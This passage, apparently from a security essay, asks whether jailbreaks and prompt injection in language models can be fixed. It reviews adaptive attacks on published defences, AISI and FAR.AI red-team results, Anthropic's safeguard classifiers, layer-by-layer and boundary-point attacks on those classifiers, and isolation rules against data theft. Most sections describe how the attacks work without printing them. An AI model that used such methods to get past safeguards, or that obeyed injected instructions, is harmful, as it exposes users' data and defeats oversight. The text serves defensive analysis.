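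The gatekeeper can still be completely safe if it is allowed to reject some harmless programs. Pérez-Acle recommends this approach, using a list that includes everything the gatekeeper must admit and nothing it must refuse. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the hard cases arose mainly when someone designed a program to cause them. The theorem is about programs, not prompts, and Pérez-Acle explicitly does not claim that deployed agents fail.

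Nobody has proved that an ordinary language model must always have a jailbreak. The theorems support only the conclusion that a developer who wants a guarantee against harmful requests may have to refuse some harmless ones. They don't estimate how many. Tests are needed to measure that, and to measure how hard models are to jailbreak in practice.

### What testers have found

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of published defences. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Almost no attacks had succeeded against most of these defences in their original evaluations, but many of those evaluations relied on fixed lists of old attacks, or on automated attacks not adapted to the defence.

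Nasr and colleagues let the attacker adapt by trying a prompt, seeing how well it did, and using the result to write a better one. They automated this in several ways and also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. They put no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could hold at all, not how much computing power it would take to break.

| How the defence works | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
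|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Extra wording in the prompt | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on examples of attacks | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Training on examples of attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate model that detects attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
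| A separate model that detects attacks | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden test that the attacker cannot see | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| A hidden test that the attacker cannot see | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

Success rates had been far lower in the older tests, where fixed attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign only 2% of the time and against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1%. On a selection of the defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of scenarios, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

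The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the team tested each one on different tasks. They also don't measure the full set of safeguards around a leading commercial model, since the team mostly tested defences one at a time. The tests assumed an attacker with ample computing power and detailed feedback, who is stronger than most real attackers. But Nasr and colleagues point to a longer history that makes the results more worrying. For about a decade, researchers have studied small changes to images that cause software to misidentify them, and variants of known attacks have regularly broken the published defences. The training method that helped was to generate new attacks throughout training, but it protected only against the kinds of attack the trainers used.

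#### Expert hours

AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In one comparison, both tests aimed to get answers to requests about biological misuse. The experts took 10 minutes to break one leading system and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. An attack that was already public worked on the first system, while the second required a new one.

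The two figures come from different systems, so they do not show one developer's model improving over time. They may also not represent other fields, because biological misuse is among the most heavily defended. Davies reports that safeguards on recent models still varied between providers, with some lasting about 30 minutes and others about five hours.

Still, the increase in effort is progress against all but the most patient attackers, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts. The increase came from deliberate work on safeguards. General ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack among models in a public competition, so waiting for more capable models is unlikely to solve the problem.

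AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it has tested, and the jailbroken models answered almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards. Davies says that whenever defenders have made progress, the institute's attackers have developed more sophisticated methods, and considers the problem far from solved.

#### A leaderboard with two zeros

The research group FAR.AI tested more models in a more uniform way, and some of them withstood the attacks. For its *AI Security Leaderboard*, it combined 67 known techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 put together by an experienced tester. The testers tried every attack on a small set of harmful requests, and attacks that worked at least half the time went on to harder rounds. They applied their 75% threshold only in the last round, which used 72 requests in each field.

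The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $278 each. The tester's smaller set included 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither set included any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding one for either model would cost at least $14,000. That figure is a statistical lower limit for someone who searches at random with FAR.AI's tools. The true cost could be much higher, or there might be nothing for that method to find.

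The zeros are the best evidence in any of these tests that susceptibility to jailbreaks is not permanent, but FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, because running them against every model and request would have cost too much. Such attacks defeated the defences in the study by Nasr and colleagues, and FAR.AI acknowledges that they can be especially effective against the strongest models, where fixed attacks tend to stop working. The zero for GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore compatible with the universal jailbreak for cyberattacks that AI Frontiers mentions. The results also apply to each model only as it was in June and July 2026, when the tests took place.

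Automated attacks still sometimes succeed against Anthropic's models outside the fields that FAR.AI covered. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used attacks that adapt as they go, on a wider range of requests that included misinformation and fraud. It counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, confirmed it. The most successful method worked on 5.0% of requests to Fable 5, 8.5% of those to Opus 4.8 and 8.8% of those to the newer Fable 5.1.

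The models failed on different kinds of requests. Opus 4.8 was weakest on technical requests such as ransomware, where both Fable models gave almost no help. Fable 5.1 complied with 45.6% of requests about psychological manipulation, and Fable 5 was the worst of the three on misinformation. Most of these failures are narrow, and many are less dangerous than help with a weapon. But a developer that fixes one model's weaknesses evidently cannot assume that its next model will be stronger in every area.

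### Repairing one jailbreak at a time

Developers repair particular jailbreaks all the time, which is the first reason to doubt that susceptibility is permanent. FAR.AI had to adapt most of the techniques it collected, because it expected companies to have blocked the exact prompts that circulate online. When the developer hosts the model, one repair protects every customer. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported one such repair, the classifier that Anthropic added after the Amazon report. Even Vassilev, whose theorem is supposed to show that no policy is enough, recommends searching for new attacks and updating the policy to cover them. A factory owner with a flawed controller can rarely get comparable repairs.

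These repairs can eventually remove the whole class of jailbreaks only if they also stop attacks the developer has not seen. FAR.AI's experience suggests that they often don't, since the idea behind a blocked prompt tends to work again in new wording. For example, the tester found 10 universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in the next version, Grok 4.5. In each of the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

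*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* accepts that learning to recognise attacks works "to a point", but explains that each kind of input a model learns to distrust makes it a little less useful to the people it is meant to obey. A model that has learned to distrust fake reasoning must also distrust its own if it cannot tell the two apart. An agent that treats every request to upload a file as a possible theft will hesitate when its user wants to send one.

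However, repairs do seem to accumulate when a company keeps making them. FAR.AI attributes the strength of the best safeguards to more than a year of work on several layers of defence, and AISI's seven hours also support this view. The decline of SQL injection gives little reason to expect that prompt injection, named only in 2022, will also become rare with time. SQL injection remained common for many years because websites were slow to adopt an available cure, and developers of language models have no equivalent to adopt.

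Individual jailbreaks seem to be temporary on a well-maintained hosted model, but the susceptibility that produces them seems to persist. There is no proof that it is permanent, but no one has removed it from a general-purpose model, so owners who plan on a fix arriving soon are taking a risk.

### The cause that fits best

Of the four causes of permanent flaws in controllers and chips, the one that best fits jailbreaks is a property that customers want. Spectre lasts because prediction makes processors fast. Language models remain open to jailbreaks because they respond to almost any wording on almost any subject. A developer can remove the flaw, as the bank's chatbot with 20 approved questions shows, but hardly anyone will, because such limits also make a model less useful. A model that refuses whole subjects would be safer, but chemists, doctors and security engineers would lose much of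 what they use it for.

Susceptibility to jailbreaks has a cause beyond the design of present models. Whether a request is harmful often depends on what the user intends, and the text may not reveal it. FAR.AI asked specialists to review its test requests, which were meant to be dangerous whatever the user's purpose. In chemistry and explosives the reviewers partly disagreed, and some noted that without a stated intention a request could have a legitimate use. If experts can't agree about a request they have time to study, it is unrealistic to expect a model to judge every such request correctly when a user is trying to mislead it.

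Developers can remove part of the flaw from the model itself by leaving dangerous material out of its training. A model that never learned how to make a particular weapon cannot explain it, whatever the prompt. AISI reports early evidence that developers can leave out some harmful material and keep the model's harmless abilities, though it is unclear how precisely this works. The method could not go very far, because some dangerous knowledge is also ordinary chemistry or programming. Where the harmful material can be separated cleanly, leaving it out would be closer to a true patch than any amount of refusal training.

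Removing knowledge from a model would do little against prompt injection. An agent that can send its user's email can also send it to a thief, and the user wants it to keep that ability. But prompt injection may prove less permanent than jailbreaks, because it is usually possible to say who wrote a sentence, and the software that assembles the prompt already has this information. A future model might learn to track authorship while losing little of its usefulness. This would not solve the problem completely, since an assistant that reads email has to act on some of what strangers write, such as a new time for a meeting. Current models judge the speaker largely by style, and for them prompt injection is as unpatchable as jailbreaks.

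The other causes matter less for hosted models. A developer can change a hosted model at any time, unlike code in read-only memory. A design with separate channels for instructions and data might well break existing products, but compatibility is not yet the obstacle, because nobody has such a design that is as capable as current models.

Developers of open-weight models cannot patch jailbreaks in the copies people already have, as AISI points out, so these copies resemble factory equipment that never receives the maker's fix. Even a single jailbreak can be permanent on these copies, because anyone who wants to use it can keep the old file.

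## Compensating controls: protections outside the flawed component

An owner who cannot remove a flaw can still place a protection between the flaw and the attacker. Security standards call this a compensating control. They set conditions for it because a company could otherwise excuse any missing protection by pointing to one it already had. For language models, the nearest equivalent is the safeguard classifier. By the strictest of these standards, classifiers do well against ordinary attackers in the few fields they cover but fall short against skilled and patient ones.

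### Three definitions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes baselines, which are lists of the protections a federal computer system should have. Its glossary defines *compensating controls* as controls "employed in lieu of the controls in the baselines" that provide "equivalent or comparable protection". For example, if an old machine cannot require a password, an agency might keep it in a locked room and admit only the staff who need it. The definition covers any missing protection, including a missing patch.

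IEC 62443, a series of international standards for industrial plants, uses the word "countermeasure" because plant engineers already use "control" for running a physical process. One part of the series, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), defines a countermeasure as any step or piece of equipment that makes attacks less likely to succeed, reduces their damage, or discovers and reports them. Dragos' *Understanding ISA/IEC 62443* explains that a compensating countermeasure is one the owner uses to meet a security requirement, instead of or in addition to what the equipment can do by itself.

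The IEC 62443 series grades security in levels. The owner sets a target level for each zone of the plant, and each component has a level it can reach unaided. An engineer's blog post, Huehn's *Terminology in IEC 62443*, points out that the series is inconsistent about whether countermeasures outside a component raise the component's own level. In the parts about whole systems, they do not. A weak controller keeps its low level, but the owner may use it in a zone with a higher target because an outside countermeasure makes up the difference. In the part about components, a controller can apparently meet a requirement with the help of outside countermeasures. A draft revision renames these "supporting measures".

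The stricter reading suits language models better, because a classifier doesn't make the model itself any harder to jailbreak, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the classifier out.

The most detailed conditions come from PCI DSS, the standard for companies that handle payment cards. Under the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), a company may use a compensating control only if a legitimate, documented technical or business constraint keeps it from meeting a requirement. The council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Compensating Controls vs Customized Approach* notes that the constraint is often an old system that nobody can update. According to the standard and WithPCI, a website that reprints it, the control must:

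- meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement
- provide a similar level of defence, enough to offset the risk behind that requirement
- go "above and beyond" the standard's other requirements
- address the additional risk that comes from not meeting the original requirement
- address the requirement now and in the future, since it cannot make up for a task the company skipped in the past

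Under the third test, for example, a company that cannot encrypt its passwords may not offer complex passwords and a lockout after failed attempts as compensation, because the standard already requires both. They would not help anyway, since an eavesdropper can read a complex password as easily as a simple one.

The company must also record how it tested the control and will maintain it, and an assessor reviews the control every year. The council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* adds that an assessor who helped design or install a control may not assess it.

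### A virtual patch

A virtual patch is a filter placed in front of a flawed component to block the input an attacker needs to exploit the flaw. The flaw remains, but an attacker whose input must pass through the filter cannot reach it.

A water company might have an old controller that keeps a tank filled. The controller accepts three commands over the network: report the water level, change the set point, and stop the program. It does not check who sent them, and its maker no longer issues fixes. A stranger on the network could flood the site by stopping the program while the pump is running.

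The company puts a gateway on the only cable to the controller. The gateway reads the part of each message that names the command. It passes requests for the water level if they come from the operators' screen, and a new set point only if the value is between one and three metres. It drops every command to stop the program and records the attempt. An engineer who needs to stop the program has to go to the site and plug a laptop into the controller.

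This works well because the filter has few commands to distinguish. In Modbus, a common industrial protocol, each command is identified by a single byte, so there are at most 256, and the company can send them all through the gateway to see which get through. The company needs to think harder about how the allowed commands could be misused, because an attacker who takes over the operators' screen could still move the set point up and down all night and wear out the pump.

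PCI DSS gives a similar example for a flaw that has no update yet. A company could divide its network, let only the necessary devices reach the vulnerable interface, and monitor all traffic sent to it. None of these measures would be enough alone in this example, which combines all three.

#### The cable behind the gateway

The gateway protects the controller only from messages that pass through it. *Securing The Forgotten Link* (Kaniewski, Lohmiller et al., 2025) compares 11 ways to protect the cable between the gateway and the controller, where messages still travel without encryption or any check on the sender. Some are physical, such as cable locks and seals. Others run on the gateway, such as an alarm that sounds when someone unplugs the cable. The last is regular inspection by staff.

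The team rated each measure for cost, reliability, speed of detection and the kinds of attack it counters, then chose combinations for two hypothetical sites. An unattended electricity station got a cabinet with a door sensor, a filter that accepts only the controller's network address, and regular requests for the controller to identify itself. A driverless factory vehicle got the same address filter, the unplugging alarm, and a check on the device's packet numbering. If an attacker inserted a device into the cable to alter messages, both combinations could detect the tampering needed to install it but could not directly stop the attack.

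The ratings are expert judgements based on best practice because, as Kaniewski and colleagues explain, security incidents are too sporadic to provide a group of cases for comparison. Their framework can help an engineer notice a gap, but it doesn't estimate how often a chosen combination of controls would fail. The alternatives to patching that Huff and colleagues worked out for plants are also untested on real equipment. Classifiers for language models are much newer, but hundreds of people have spent thousands of hours trying to break them, and Anthropic has published the results.

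### How safeguard classifiers work

Anthropic trains its constitutional classifiers using a constitution, a written set of rules describing what is allowed and what is not. In the example from Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Anthropic has Claude write many allowed and disallowed prompts and answers, then varies them by translating them into other languages and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The classifiers learn from these examples to tell the two kinds apart. To reduce false alarms, Anthropic also trains them on harmless questions written by a contractor.

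The method makes the classifiers fairly easy to update. When a new threat appears, the developer can revise the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the model they protect.

The first version had two classifiers. One read the user's prompt, and the other read the answer as the model produced it and could cut it off partway. According to the technical paper, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the two support each other because the input classifier can block prompts designed to get round the output classifier.

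#### The first version

Anthropic first built a strict prototype. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for one jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so Anthropic built a lighter version.

The lighter version of the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%, so about one in 20 of the attacks that beat the model's own training also beat the classifiers. It required 23.7% more computing and raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough to be chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. However, the attack prompts were fixed, and Nasr and colleagues found that defences that do well against fixed attacks often fail when the attacker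 adapts.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get its model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people had done so by the end of the week. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

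The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have updated them after the first success.

#### The 2026 version

The first version's main weakness was that each classifier saw only half of the conversation. An attacker could have the model answer in code words, which looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the question. Such disguises also make the model less capable, and so less useful to the attacker. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried two attacks of this general kind on a test of difficult science questions. Claude's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with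 the other. The team worried about this gap because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's abilities less.

Anthropic therefore built a classifier that reads the answer together with the question. It was more robust but used 50% more compute, so the team looked for a way to decide, using little compute, which conversations needed it.

They settled on a linear probe, which reuses the internal values, called activations, that a language model already computes as it processes each token. The probe multiplies each value by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. In training, the team averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd word would not set off an alarm. Because the probe reads activations, the theorems by Ball and colleagues about filters that see only text do not apply to it.

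If the probe's score is high, the exchange goes to the full classifier, which the team made by further training Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The final score is a weighted average:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Only about 5.5% of traffic reaches this second stage. Anthropic puts the cost of the whole system at roughly 1% extra computing.

Cunningham and colleagues paid testers to attack each version and counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

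| Version | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 1,000 attempts | Normal traffic refused | Computing cost (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

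Testers attacked the final version for about 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The reduction in compute is clear, but the gain in security is less certain because it rests on the discovery of a single high-risk jailbreak. If the final version were as weak as the version in the first row, testers would have been expected to find 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts. Assuming discoveries are independent, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. Paid testers may also not be the strongest attackers. None of them found a jailbreak that got full answers to all eight questions from the version in the third row, but experts outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

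The improvement in refusals is also smaller than Anthropic's figure of 87% suggests. That figure compares the new rate of 0.05% with the original system's 0.38%, but when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their comparison, it refused 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The 0.05% comes from a month-long shadow trial in December 2025, in which the system scored real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 alongside the existing safeguards.

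### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

A classifier produces a score, and the developer sets the threshold above which the system blocks a request. Setting the threshold low creates a safety margin, like the one Anthropic used for Claude Fable 5.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and a plain request for help with a weapon scores 95. If the threshold for blocking is 90, an attacker only has to find a wording that lowers the score by a few points. Moving the threshold to 50 means the attacker has to lower the score by more than 45 points, so a wording that lowers it by 20 is still blocked. But the system then also blocks everything between 50 and 90, which might include a student's question about how a nerve agent affects the body.

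The minor jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 got no further than this margin. The margin therefore also gives the developer some warning, because attackers may get partway through it before they defeat it.

A virtual patch rarely has to block legitimate requests. The water company's gateway can block the stop command and still allow every request for the water level, because the two messages are easy to tell apart. A classifier that protects a language model can't separate harmful requests from harmless ones as cleanly, since a student and a poisoner may ask the same question.

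An average refusal rate can also hide differences between users. A rate of 0.05% means one request in 2,000, which most users would never notice. But Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A biologist who works near the forbidden subjects all day may have harmless requests refused every week, and may switch to a less careful company's model.

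### Two attacks on classifiers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether a computer could find universal jailbreaks for the best classifiers without human ingenuity. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search whose only feedback from each attempt is whether the classifier blocked it. In November 2025, AISI ran the search against the classifiers protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the one that screens prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5. The jailbreaks it found also worked on questions about biological weapons that AISI had not used in the search.

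The scores below measure how many of the expected technical details an answer contained. Before the attack, both systems scored 0%.

| | Anthropic's classifiers | GPT-5's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 tries | 39.9% | 94.3% |
| Average with simple follow-up prompting | 68% | not reported |
| Cost of the search | $330 | $210 |
| Number of queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |

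The averages leave out attempts that produced no answer, so they overstate how often the attack works. The low prices are also misleading, because Davies and colleagues spent months developing the method and needed a separate jailbreak, found by a person, to overcome the model's own refusals. According to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the attack even with the institute's help. The search also set off the classifiers a huge number of times, which would probably get an ordinary customer banned, but the institute's accounts were exempt.

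The paper does not specify which version of Anthropic's classifiers were attacked, and the test took place before the December trial of the 2026 version. The result therefore doesn't contradict the 1,700 hours of testing, but it shows how much such testing can miss. The first version had also withstood thousands of hours of human attacks, which produced only one clearly universal jailbreak. Both companies have since added defences against this particular search. Davies and colleagues doubt that better classifiers alone can stop it, because it relies on properties that all such classifiers share.

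#### Taking the layers one at a time

In *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth et al., 2025), FAR.AI, the research group behind the security leaderboard, studied what happens when an attacker knows that a system has several layers. The group built a system from freely available parts: a medium-sized language model, a classifier for prompts and another for answers. It set the classifiers to block 15% of harmless requests, far more than would be acceptable in a real product. With the classifiers in place, a standard jailbreak technique that often worked on the unprotected model succeeded on none of the dangerous requests in the test set.

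The researchers' own attack, which deals with each layer in turn, succeeded on 71% and took 507 hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor to develop. In a second test, they prepared the attack on a different system that they controlled, then used it on the target without first practising on the complete system. This took 15 hours of computing and succeeded on 33%.

McKenzie and colleagues' system was weaker than the best commercial ones, so the percentages do not apply to those, but the team found weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking their layers separately. The layers in the team's own system gave some protection against the new attack, which worked less often than the standard technique did on the unprotected model. However, a score of 0% meant only that the testers had used an attack designed for a single layer.

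### Why layers may not multiply

It is tempting to multiply the failure rates of separate layers. If two filters each miss 5% of attacks, the chance that both miss the same attack seems to be 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. But that is right only if the filters fail independently. The general rule is:

chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses what the first missed

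Suppose two filters each miss 5% of all attacks, but the second misses 60% of those that get past the first, because the same disguises fool both. Together they miss 5% × 60%, or 3%, of all attacks. That is 12 times the 0.25% they would miss if their failures were independent.

Classifiers are likely to share blind spots if a developer trains them on the same examples or builds them from similar models. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. The scores of their two separate classifiers were more closely correlated than those of the probe and a classifier. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute. This is good evidence that adding a different kind of layer protects better than adding another of the same kind. The comparison may overstate the benefit a little, because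 the team chose the best weighting on the same exchanges it used for the comparison.

These measurements also describe attacks that people had already made. An attacker who knows about both layers will look for the cases where both fail, even if those cases are rare in a random sample.

This search is much easier if the attacker can tell which filter blocked an attempt. Suppose two independent filters each let through 5% of random attempts. An attacker who learns only whether an attempt was blocked needs about 400 attempts on average to get past both. If the attacker also learns which filter blocked it, and can keep what worked on the first while working on the second, about 20 attempts for each may be enough. McKenzie and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 revealed which layer had blocked a request, and that an attacker could work it out for GPT-5. They advise developers to make all refusals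 look alike and take equally long.

### Classifiers under the card industry's tests

Developers of language models can easily show a constraint that justifies a compensating control, since nobody knows how to make a capable model that is immune to jailbreaks. A classifier serves the same intent as the missing protection, a model that reliably refuses dangerous requests, because both keep dangerous answers from the user. The classifier's rigour is harder to establish. The gateway in front of the water company's controller looks for one known command, while a classifier has to recognise every way of asking for a whole class of help, including ways nobody has thought of yet.

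The classifier is also a model that learned from examples, so carefully chosen wording can mislead it in much the same way as the model it protects. A plant would have a similar weakness if it protected a controller that accepts commands from anyone with a gateway that sometimes does the same. McKenzie and colleagues met this problem in their own experiments when they used a third model to judge whether the answers were harmful. They had to delete the attack text from the answers first in case it misled the judge too.

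Whether classifiers provide a level of defence similar to that of a sound model depends on the attacker. Someone with a few evenings to spare is unlikely to get past the best classifiers, so they protect against that person almost as well as a sound model would. AISI's results show that this does not hold against a well-funded group with specialists and time. Anthropic designed the classifiers mainly to stop less skilled attackers, so they may meet that aim without providing a similar level of defence against skilled ones.

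Classifiers go beyond what a developer would do anyway, as a compensating control should. More refusal training would not count, for the same reason that complex passwords do not make up for missing encryption. A second classifier trained on the same data might technically count, but it probably deserves little credit because it would tend to miss the same attacks as the first.

The classifiers in these studies address only part of the additional risk. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a successful jailbreak could do the most harm, but they don't stop a jailbreak that helps with fraud. They are also poorly suited to prompt injection, because an instruction such as "forward this email" contains nothing harmful in itself. A filter would have to detect whether the user wanted the email forwarded.

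Classifiers differ most from a virtual patch on the requirement to keep working in the future. The old controller's stop command will be the same in ten years, so the gateway's rule will still be right. A classifier can become outdated as soon as someone finds a new kind of disguise. A probe depends on the internal activity of one model, so the developer needs to train another for the next model. A yearly review would be too slow, but developers can at least retrain a classifier within the lifetime of the product.

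The card industry bars assessors from reviewing defences they helped to design, and this rule would also cause difficulty for language models. Anthropic designed its classifiers and ran most of the published tests on them, although it hired outsiders for the attacks. AISI is more independent and has found serious weaknesses, but it also works with Anthropic and OpenAI to develop their defences, so it could not assess any that it had helped to design.

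## Isolation: limiting what a compromised component can do

Isolation means limiting what can reach a component and what the component can reach. Unlike a filter, which has to detect a harmful message to stop it, isolation can help even when an attack goes undetected, because it limits what an attacker can do after taking over the component. It is the strongest protection now available against prompt injection, but it helps much less against jailbreaks, where the harm often comes from the answer itself.

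### Zones, one-way links and air gaps

If every computer in a plant can send messages to every other, an intruder who takes over an office laptop has a path to the controllers. Under the IEC 62443 standards, owners therefore divide a plant into zones of equipment with the same security needs. The communication channels between zones are grouped into conduits, and the owner decides what may pass through each one. In the guide by Stouffer and colleagues, network security is one of five layers of defence, alongside management, physical, hardware and software security.

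The water company with the old controller could put the controller, the pump and the operators' screen in one zone and the office computers in another. Managers want to see the water level, so the controller's zone sends copies of its readings to a server in a small zone between the two, and the office computers fetch them from there. Someone who takes over an office laptop can then read the water level but has no direct route to the pump. The equipment that stops the pump in an emergency should have its own zone, so that an intruder who controls the pump cannot also disable the shutdown.

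Firewalls usually enforce these limits, but a firewall can have flaws, and an engineer may open a connection for a repair and forget to close it. A one-way data link, or data diode, physically removes the return path. In a common design, an optical fibre has a light source at the plant's end and only a light sensor at the office end, so readings can leave the plant but nothing can come back along the fibre, whatever an attacker does to the software at either end. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission allows data to flow only outwards from the most critical systems in a nuclear power plant. The drawback is that engineers cannot use such a link to adjust or repair anything remotely.

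An air gap goes further and leaves a network with no connection to any other. People still have to bring in new software and changes to the controllers' programs, usually on laptops or USB drives.

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, crossed an air gap in this way. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, whose control network was not connected to the internet. The worm could spread on USB drives, and the security company Symantec traced the infections it studied to five organisations in Iran. Someone probably carried it into the plant on a drive or an engineer's laptop, though nobody has publicly established how. Once inside, it changed the centrifuges' speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009, and outside analysts think Stuxnet was the likely reason.

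The air gap prevented the attackers from controlling the worm from outside, so they built all its instructions into it beforehand. The air gap failed because the plant could not operate without files from elsewhere. An owner with an air gap still has to check what people carry across it, and needs zones inside it in case something gets through.

### How browsers adapted to Spectre

Web browsers run programs written by strangers. They have long had rules that stop a page from one website reading another site's data, but pages from different sites often ran in the same process. A process is a running program whose memory the operating system keeps separate from that of other processes. Spectre, the processor flaw, let a malicious page bypass the browser's rules and read data elsewhere in its process.

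Google's Chrome engineers concluded that they could not reliably prevent this. They began to assume that a page's code can read everything in its own process, so they kept other sites' secrets out of that process by giving each website its own. This design is called site isolation. If a news page contains an advertisement from another site, the advertisement runs in a separate process. The browser also refuses to deliver some kinds of data to the wrong process. For example, if a malicious page requests a bank's account records as if they were a picture, the browser can withhold them.

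Google had been developing site isolation for years as a defence against other flaws. By July 2018 it had turned the feature on for 99% of Chrome's desktop users, which increased memory use by about 10% to 13%. Phones have less memory to spare, so in 2019 Chrome for Android isolated only sites where users enter passwords, and only on phones with enough memory.

Site isolation leaves the processor's flaw in place, and a page can still read anything in its own process. But engineers now only have to track which site each piece of data belongs to, which is much easier than telling malicious code from harmless code.

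### Treating the model as compromised

The equivalent assumption for a language model is that anyone whose text it has read may control what it does next. David C recommends designing systems on that assumption, using ordinary software to restrict what the system can do, whatever the model outputs. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) observe in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that work since 2024 has converged on enforcing security outside the model.

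#### Dropping privileges

David C endorses a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. For example, a stranger can send the user an email but cannot search the user's inbox or move the user's money, so a model that has read the stranger's email should be unable to do those things either.

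Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation described a similar rule for ordinary programs in the 1970s. A program that reads less trustworthy data loses the right to change more trustworthy data. A well-known drawback is that a program that reads from many sources soon has hardly any rights left. An assistant that has read a morning's email would have only the rights of its least trusted sender. The developer can restore its rights by starting a new session, but the assistant then no longer has the emails. If it carries over a summary, the summary may include an attacker's instructions.

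#### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A less strict approach is to avoid dangerous combinations of abilities. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content for the agent to collect private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three abilities stops this kind of theft.

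Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such attacks, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed most of them quickly, usually by closing the route by which stolen data could leave. These fixes were a form of isolation, since the models could still be misled. A user who connects tools from several suppliers can't rely on such fixes, because no single vendor controls the combination. The route can also be easy to overlook, since even loading an image from a website can send data to that site.

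The trifecta covers theft, but an agent that cannot send anything out could still delete its user's files. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the third ability to include making changes. Within one session, it allows an agent to do only two of the following without supervision: process untrustworthy input, have access to private data or sensitive systems, and make changes or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must approve the agent's actions.

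Meta applies the rule to an imaginary assistant, Email-Bot, which receives a spam email with instructions to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. The developer can prevent the theft by letting Email-Bot read only messages from trusted senders, by denying it access to the real inbox, or by requiring a person's approval before it writes to anyone new. An agent may also change its abilities partway through a session. For example, it could research a subject online with no access to company data, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens the company's files.

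Meta acknowledges that an agent following the rule can still fail, for instance when a user accepts a warning without reading it. The rule also addresses only the most serious consequences of prompt injection. An agent with only two of the abilities could still give its user a false summary of a document, which could be serious if the document is a contract.

### Six designs for agents

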